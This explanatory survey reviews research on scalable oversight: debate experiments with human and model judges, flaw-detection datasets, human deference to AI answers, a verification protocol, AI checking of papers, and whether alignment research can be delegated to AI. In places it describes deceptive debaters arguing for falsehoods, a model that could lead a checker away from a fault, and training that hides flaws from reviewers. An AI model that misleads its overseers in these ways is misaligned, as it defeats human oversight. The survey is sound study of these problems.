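| Judge | Correct before the debate (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
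| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly without the debate, and seeing the debate made it less accurate.

Carro and colleagues also told model judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the paper's title is too sweeping. The instructions also told the model both to argue from its assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may just have been following the first part.

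### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains part of the difference. A judge can run a program on a failing input or compare two grids, but a dispute about graduate-level chemistry may end in a claim that only a chemist can assess. The participants in Carro and colleagues' study could not test the facts either. At best they could notice that one side's story was more consistent, which may be why their gains were modest.

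Debate helped one judge on programming problems but not two others on problems of the same kind, so the task alone can't explain the results. Those experiments also differed in the judge and its critic. The choice of judge may also help explain Gemma's losses, since a small model that can't test an argument may simply follow the more persuasive one. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate, because debaters have little to add when the gap is small and the judge can't follow them when it is large. But the human judges improved even though their gap was probably the largest, so ability on tests can't be the only relevant difference between judges.

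The rules also differed. The critic in the May study chose its own side, while each debater in the other two studies had to defend an assigned answer, so one debater was always defending a wrong one. When that debater is a capable model, the judge has to resist skilled arguments for a falsehood. The baselines differed too. One adviser who argues for its own answer is easier to beat than two advisers who disagree, because with two the judge already knows from their disagreement that something is in dispute. Nobody has yet varied the task, the judge and the rules one at a time.

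Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), measured the gap in ability between overseer and opponent on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. Models played four games in which a weaker overseer faced a stronger opponent: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a hidden backdoor in code, and a war game. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in each of the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that all of these rates declined as the overseen system became stronger. Engels and colleagues also considered a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, but errors can accumulate along it. If each of three links independently succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 73% of the time.

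### The right verdict for the wrong reason

All of these studies count correct verdicts. Suppose a critic claims that the dose in a treatment plan is too high, and the judge rejects the plan. If the dose is fine but the patient is allergic to the drug, the verdict is right even though the critic's claim is wrong. An experiment that records only the verdict counts this as a success. The same judge would also reject a good plan if a critic made the same claim about it.

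Recchia and colleagues created the FindTheFlaws datasets so that researchers could check whether a critic or judge has found the real fault. Each dataset contains long solutions marked with where the error is or what is wrong.

| Dataset | Subject | Size | Where the flaws come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 inserted errors, and people checked their location |
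| Adversarial MedQA | Medical examinations | 319 questions | GPT-4 answered, and two clinicians assessed its reasoning |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | 452 arguments | Models argued both sides, and experts reviewed every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into half the programs, and tests confirmed them |

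Arguments for correct verdicts were often faulty. Python650 includes a model-written argument for the correct verdict on every program ("it works" or "it has a bug"), and programmers found problems with 323 of 648 of these arguments, about half. A judge that accepted all 648 would have had a perfect score on verdicts, so an experiment that counts only verdicts can miss many faulty arguments. GPT-4 wrote these arguments in 2023 or 2024, and newer models may do better.

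The datasets also show how hard it is to establish what the real errors are. In the arguments about surgery, two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences. At least one objected to 1,077, but both objected to only 598 (56%) of those. The doctors were auditing the text rather than responding to each other's objections, so they might have agreed more often if each had seen what the other had found.

Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical examination question and could search online, but each agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer. The clinicians had also read GPT-4's answers, 80% of which were wrong because the researchers had selected questions that were hard for the model. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did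 badly on this set. One clinician's agreement with the official answers then rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' hardly changed, so at least one clinician had apparently been trusting the model too much.

### Help that mostly encourages trust

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) investigated this tendency in *Confirmation Bias*, presented at the AAAI conference. They began with an influential 2022 result that looked like successful oversight. Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone.

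There is a simpler explanation. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest, where the model is right 75% of the time. Together they get

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%.

The person and the model together do better than the model alone, but the person has not caught any mistakes in areas she doesn't know. When the model knows everything she knows, pairing them this way adds nothing.

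Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the original conversations and found signs of such deference on the general-knowledge questions. Conversations that ended in a correct answer had fewer human messages on average (4.5 compared with 5.6), and people did best when they asked the model nothing. This evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The researchers found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where people had no knowledge of their own to use.

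They then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, significantly more often than the people who talked to it, who were right 69% of the time. A second group also read a very short debate, with one argument for each answer, and was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

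The main experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. They read a detailed answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research and help them check whether its argument was accurate.

The guidance produced no overall advantage. The researchers recruited enough people for a good chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48, but they could have missed a smaller one. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. A person who expects the answer to be right may search for pages that support it and stop when she finds some.

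This form of help is less specific than a claimed error. A judge given a research question knows where to look, but she still has to find the fault and recognise it. The labellers in OpenAI's 2022 summary experiment were shown the suspected fault itself, and they found more of the planted flaws. The models in the AAAI study date from 2023, and Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several rounds, so their results are weak evidence about the best oversight methods available now. They do supply a useful baseline. An oversight method should do better than a person who accepts everything the model says, particularly on questions where the model is wrong.

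### Mistakes that many judges share

If judges make random mistakes, a second or third judge can correct many of them. Suppose each judge is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is wrong 21.6% of the time, and a majority vote of seven 12.6%. If all the judges share a misconception, the majority is wrong whenever one judge is, and debaters can exploit that misconception.

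Hilton and Irving, who have worked on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, have proposed building debates whose conclusion still holds if people answer a small share of the underlying questions wrongly. This doesn't require anyone to find the misconceptions first. Like a stable argument in prover-estimator debate, such a debate can't depend on any single answer. The remedy fails if the same misconception affects most of the questions, as it might when people judge every study by whether they like its conclusion.

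Another possibility is to use a jury with varied members, which Carro and colleagues tested with people and models. Combining the votes of people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

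For models, the makeup of the jury mattered more than its size. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 received different beliefs and discussed the debate. A copy in the minority switched to the majority's answer in 25.8% of cases when its own answer was correct, but in only 17.7% when its own was wrong. When the jury contained different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up correct answers in 18.7% of cases and wrong ones in 25.8%. Discussion improved the accuracy of these varied juries from 58.3% to 64.3% when they had seven members. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't say which helped. Going from three judges to seven produced no significant improvement in any arrangement, as one would expect if the judges' errors were not independent.

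### True statements that mislead

A judge can also go wrong without believing anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice truthfully argues that it is. She could use several kinds of evidence, but she chooses facts that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about who is to blame.

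Bob has no error to point out, because every statement is true. He also has little reason to object, since the reward depends only on the debate's verdict about safety. The rules for exposing lies therefore don't apply to the second message, even though it may affect what the judge does next.

The paper measures how much a debate can reveal about such a hidden question. It uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step and Bob may challenge a report that is too inaccurate. Alice adds an amount Δ to every report if the hidden answer is yes and subtracts it if the answer is no. If Δ is small enough, Bob's check can't distinguish the shift from sampling error, and Alice wins about as often as an honest debater would.

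One shifted report reveals almost nothing, but the shifts add up. The information grows in proportion to

Δ² × (number of steps),

until the hidden answer is as good as known. In the least demanding case that the theorem covers, Δ has to be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Revealing most of the answer then takes on the order of 2,400², or about six million, steps. That is a long debate for a person, though not for a computation that only machines read in full.

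The researchers propose letting Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single report, by asking the judge to average Alice's deviations over the last *W* steps. Averaging partly cancels random errors but not a constant shift, so the smallest shift the judge can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*. With a window of 100 steps, the judge can detect a shift a tenth as large as she could from one step, but she has to check all 100. In the paper's model, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose constant shift exceeds the threshold wins less than 1% of the time.

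This result proves that a debater can convey extra information, but not that judges form false beliefs or act on them, as the bridge example may suggest. The remedy is also limited, because it detects only numbers that are all slightly off in one direction. If Alice mentions the rusted bolts and leaves out the unusually heavy lorries, all her numbers can still be accurate. A person could object that she has left out something relevant, but judging that objection requires understanding the whole subject, not just one statement.

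### Accepting an answer only after passed checks

Most people who use an AI system have one model and no opposing debater. Zhang and colleagues designed a protocol for this situation. The person chooses what to check, the model supplies the details, and only a passed check counts as evidence. The person may ask for explanations, but these don't count, however eloquent they are. The protocol ends in rejection if a check fails or time runs out.

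The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by

1 / (1 − *c*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*. If her values for *q* and *c* are right, she accepts a false claim with a probability of at most *δ*, whatever the model says.

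Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices. The person checking it wants *δ* to be 5%, so she needs evidence of 20. She can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed result by a random column of zeros and ones, then compare the outcomes. A wrong result passes this check at most half the time. If she makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes bring it to 32.

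Suppose she performs each check correctly only 90% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the evidence by about 1.8, so she needs six passes. Her own mistakes can also make a true claim fail. The protocol guarantees acceptance of a true claim only if she performs all six checks correctly, which happens about 53% of the time. With 99% reliability, she needs five checks and performs them all correctly about 95% of the time. Careful checking therefore matters even more for accepting good work than for rejecting bad work.

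The method is much less useful when only a few checks can reveal the fault. For the conference schedule with 200 requirements, the organiser would need 598 random checks to reach the same 5% limit, even if she never made a mistake, so she would do better to check each requirement once.

She can instead ask about whatever she suspects, and a good question may expose the conflict at once. But the model's answers influence what she asks next, so a deceptive model could lead her away from the fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore have her mix these questions with random checks at a rate fixed in advance. Only the random checks count toward the guarantee, so if she uses the matrix test in half of the rounds, she needs 11 passed rounds instead of five.

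Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model in place of the person. For some pairs of models, the answers the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they were not. When the researchers told the first model to defend wrong answers, the second model rejected most of the defences. No people took part, so the value of *c* for a real reviewer remains unknown.

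## Research delegated to AI: faults with no single location

Some errors in a research paper are as easy to point to as a crash in a program. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for such errors in 2,500 machine-learning papers from two leading conferences and a journal. One model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed claims it judged false. The researchers then checked all 316 remaining claims in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

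One confirmed claim was that a paper's text gave 500 optimisation steps while its table gave 1,000. A judge can check this by reading just two passages. Another claim took more work to check. A paper stated a theorem that a certain kind of neural network never gives two different graphs the same description, and the checker objected that one step of the proof didn't follow. Since a theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, the judge looked for a counterexample.

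The model had found the faulty step, but the human judge had to supply the counterexample. In it, each graph has two unconnected nodes with a number on each. The network updates the numbers once, swapping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and the description collects the numbers from before and after. A graph that starts with 0 and 2 ends with 1 and 3, and a graph that starts with 1 and 3 ends with 0 and 2. Both get the description {0, 1, 2, 3}, so the theorem is false.

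The judges agreed with the checker less often about how much a mistake mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 potentially substantive and the judges called 86 substantive, but only 62 were in both groups, so they disagreed about 38. Most mistakes were minor, but in one paper a single invalid inequality undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The 83% figure comes from papers in which the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, and the judges were the people who built the checker. Some false alarms came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text, such as a lost square-root sign. Bianchi and colleagues found the conversion errors fairly easy to recognise.

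To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. If it finds naturally occurring errors at the same rate, it missed about 175, or roughly three per paper, in addition to the 263 confirmed mistakes.

Bianchi and colleagues also told the checker to ignore experimental design, novelty and writing quality, so the 83% applies only to mistakes with a clear right answer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) likewise planted only objective errors with a definite location. It found false-positive rates below 10% for most of the 12 systems it tested.

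### Errors of omission

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI systems found his first set too easily, so he made the task harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. No system flagged the omission. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a similar overall detection rate across eight subject areas. Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

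A critic can still turn an omission into a claimed error, such as "The paper doesn't say whether it reports every measure." This claim is specific, but it is about the whole text, so a judge working alone has to search all of it. If the paper's author can reply, they can refute a false claim by citing the page where the statement appears, and the judge only has to read that page. If the author has every reason to answer but can't cite anything, the judge can reasonably accept the claim.

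The omission is harder to find because there is no suspicious sentence. A critic can list everything a paper might have included, but then the judge has to assess the whole list. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning wrote 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking wrote 227 comments and caught 52. If each comment takes five minutes to judge, finding the 14 additional errors takes almost 40 extra hours. The judge might also find real faults in the original papers during that time, but Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were correct.

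### Which faults can become claims

Other faults in research are harder to put into a checkable claim, as these invented examples show:

| Fault | Claim a critic could make | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing experiment | "There is no control for X" | Look for the control and decide whether the conclusion needs it |
| One conclusion that is too strong | "The abstract says 'all models', but the paper tests one" | Compare two passages |
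| Conclusions that are slightly too strong throughout | "The paper is overconfident" | Weigh all the evidence again |
| Plan whose parts conflict | "Two teams need the same machine in May" | Compare two schedules |
| Plan with many uncertain steps | "The plan fails if any of its 40 steps fails" | Estimate the chance that all the steps succeed |
| Question that others have answered | "A paper from 2021 already answers this" | Read the earlier paper |
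| Question that isn't worth answering | "Nothing useful depends on the answer" | Know the field and the alternatives |

A missing control falls between the easy and the hard cases, because anyone can confirm that it is missing but it takes an expert to judge whether it matters. The lack of an untreated group is a serious gap in a study that concludes a drug works better than no treatment, but it may matter much less in a study that only describes side effects.

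Slight exaggeration throughout a paper is much harder to challenge. Imagine a review of 20 independent studies, each of which should multiply the odds that a treatment works by 1.1. The author uses 1.2 instead, and few judges would object to that figure for any one study. But starting from even odds, the author arrives at odds of about 38 to 1 instead of about 7 to 1. A critic would be right to say that the whole review is too confident, but the judge would have to reassess all 20 studies to confirm it.

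A plan can also fail when none of its parts is bad. If it has 40 steps and each has an independent 98% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 45% of the time. A critic can't name a faulty step but can still claim that the plan is more likely to fail than succeed, and a judge who accepts the 98% figure can check that claim with a calculator. The calculation is valid only if the steps are independent.

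How results are combined is a particular concern when many pieces of research support a decision to release an AI system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that even correct results could add up to an overconfident assessment of a system's safety. A critic that reviews each result separately would miss this problem because no single result contains an error.

### The dispute over delegating alignment research

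Some researchers want AI systems to do much of the research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One reason, which Leike gave in his 2023 talk, is that some alignment problems may have no solution simple enough for people to find, at least in the time available. He argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that this holds for alignment research as it does for other academic research. He accepted that there are exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is easier than breaking the code.

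Leike hoped that AI critics would let people obtain all the alignment research that has no flaw people could confirm once it was pointed out. But research can meet this standard either because it is sound or because people can't confirm its flaws even with a critic's help. For example, a paper that is slightly overconfident throughout could meet it.

Training may make such flaws a larger share of those that remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose that a model's papers contain 100 flaws, and judges can confirm 70 of them when a critic names them. If training removes 90% of those 70 and none of the others, 37 flaws remain, and judges can't confirm 30 of them (81%). The papers have improved, but critics are now much less useful for finding the remaining flaws.

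In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) is more pessimistic about delegation in general. By Wentworth's account, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, believes that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth uses the goods in his own house as evidence against this. He thinks that if he researched his keyboard, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a fault he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects delegated alignment research to have the same problem, because people don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for.

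Leike had used a consumer product to make the opposite point, that choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one. Both points can be true, because a buyer who easily chooses a phone may still miss a serious defect in it.

A reply in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A hidden fault in a refrigerator is evidence that checking isn't easy. It is evidence against checking being easier than producing only if the buyer could make a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to find the fault.

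Wentworth answered that his argument doesn't require most of the important properties to be hard to check. He argued that one property of an AI system is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. This is a strong answer to anyone who wants to trust AI research simply because most of it is easy to check, but it leaves open whether such a property exists and whether a critic could help people check it.

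The same discussion gives examples of checks that look very hard:

- A buyer wants the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. An AI system gives him a proof that one model is best, but he can't tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about those values.
- A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, and it fails if any part is bad. After it fails, a worker still can't tell whether his own part was at fault.
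- A company hires a contractor to write part of an app. To check the code with formal tools, it has to specify exactly what it wants, which may take as much work as writing the code.

The first and third examples are full audits, because they ask whether an output is right in every way that matters. A critic can make part of the task easier. If it says that the refrigerator's door won't open fully next to the kitchen wall, the buyer can check with a tape measure, even though he had never thought about the door. This addresses Wentworth's complaint that buyers don't know what to pay attention to, but not his other complaint, that people don't fully understand what they want. If the critic says that the refrigerator doesn't suit the buyer's long-term values, the buyer is no better able to judge that than before.

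The second example is harder for a critic because the failure shows only that some part was bad. It resembles an obfuscated argument, in which nobody can find the false step.

One commenter points out that someone who produces work has another advantage over the person who checks it. The producer can stick to methods she understands, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Another commenter replies that a good code reviewer who can't follow some code can ask for an explanation or a simpler version instead of approving it. The remaining danger is code she wrongly believes she understands. The commenter thinks such mistakes are rare with a good reviewer, and that a system designed to tolerate some errors can survive them. But a persuasive AI system could make them more common.

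Delegation can also work when people catch only some of the faults. If a client has an independent 10% chance of catching a dishonest contractor on each job, the chance of catching him at least once in 20 jobs is about 88%. That may be enough to discourage cheating, if the client can recover from the cheating that went undetected. But a 10% chance of catching a fatal flaw is far too low when the job is to make one very powerful AI system safe and a failure would be irreversible. The argument for partial checking is strongest when people can test research in stages and recover from mistakes. Wentworth gives a significant probability to people successfully delegating most alignment work, though he doesn't expect it to usually work.

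### Empirical and conceptual research

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. Much of it is empirical and looks to him like ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though it is still harder to evaluate than a task with a single score to improve. Other alignment research is conceptual, and people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith considers this a comparatively weak method and notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

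He proposes automating the empirical work first. AI systems could then run many experiments on oversight methods, including ways of detecting deception, and people could use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. The plan depends on the methods carrying over from empirical to conceptual research. A critic that is good at finding errors in experiments may be much worse at finding a bad assumption in an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

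Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To decide whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, a reader can examine its contents or look into who wrote it and how. People who review a colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may have no such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on examining the output. The first part of his analysis assumes the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone, and he treats deception as a further problem.

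### Two research questions given to AI agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference.

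The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to patch a bug in the agent software. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The paper that got a 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from their training data. The agent had to build a way to detect such drops in accuracy using information from inside the model. Its attempts failed, and it concluded that this information offered no advantage. The other paper was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent tested five traits, such as "formal"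 and "cheerful".

The reviewers' objections ranged from simple contradictions to doubts about the whole project:

| Objection | What a judge has to do |
|---|---|
| The main text and an appendix describe the recommended alarm differently | Compare two passages |
| A few failed attempts don't show that no method can work | Compare the conclusion with the list of attempts |
| The alarm copies earlier methods | Work out which alarm the agent used and read the earlier papers |
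| There is no comparison with a model trained on general instructions | Look for the comparison and decide whether the conclusion needs it |
| The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Decide how much this inflates the results |
| The five traits look hand-picked | Look for a reason for the choice and decide whether it is good enough |
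| It is unclear what problem the personality method solves | Know what researchers in the field need |

The first few objections can be stated as fairly precise claimed errors. The last can't, and it may be the most serious objection to the personality paper, because a new experiment or a corrected sentence wouldn't necessarily make the research useful. One author also objected that the prose was so dense and hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. That problem has no single location, although a critic could quote an example.

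The agents could ask a separate copy of the model to review the finished paper, and its final reviews had already raised most of the experts' main objections. It pointed out that six failed measurements didn't establish that there was no advantage, and called the personality traits "hand-picked". It didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision. So a model could describe these faults, and an expert could recognise them, even though they were spread through the paper.

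The critic was worse at ranking the faults by severity. It listed the most serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It also mostly rated the papers "weak reject", while the human experts rejected them outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which can fix an exaggerated sentence but not a badly chosen dataset. One reviewer praised the resulting paper for its honesty about its limitations and still gave it the lowest score.

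Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, but two bad papers aren't enough to establish this, because a critic that rejects everything would also have rejected both. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A person without expertise would have had to decide which reviewer to believe.

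The human judges had also spent months researching the same questions, which is partly why they could confirm faults in the agents' papers. Someone who delegates a question because she can't answer it doesn't have this advantage, so the study doesn't directly test Leike's claim that people can evaluate research that they couldn't produce. The judges also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches.

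Both questions were empirical, and Carlsmith expects people to evaluate empirical research well. The experts were confident in their evaluations, but many of their objections concerned judgements about which data to use, what a failed experiment proves and whether a result matters. Empirical papers can therefore contain conceptual faults that more experiments won't necessarily expose.

To test whether the result depended on the model, the researchers repeated the task about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent improved on the earlier attempt by using a real dataset with the kind of change the alarm was meant to detect. But its experiments were still too small, and it again made no original contribution.

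Some faults were visible only in the records of how the agents had worked. In the project about tables, the first agent dismissed all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then spent most of its remaining effort on a paper about why they had failed, and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. A reader of the paper can see which experiments the agent ran, but not how quickly it gave up on the alternatives or how much budget it had left to try others. A critic with the log can claim that the agent stopped looking for new approaches after 14 hours, and a judge can check that claim against a few entries. The judge still has to decide whether a seventh approach would have been worth trying.
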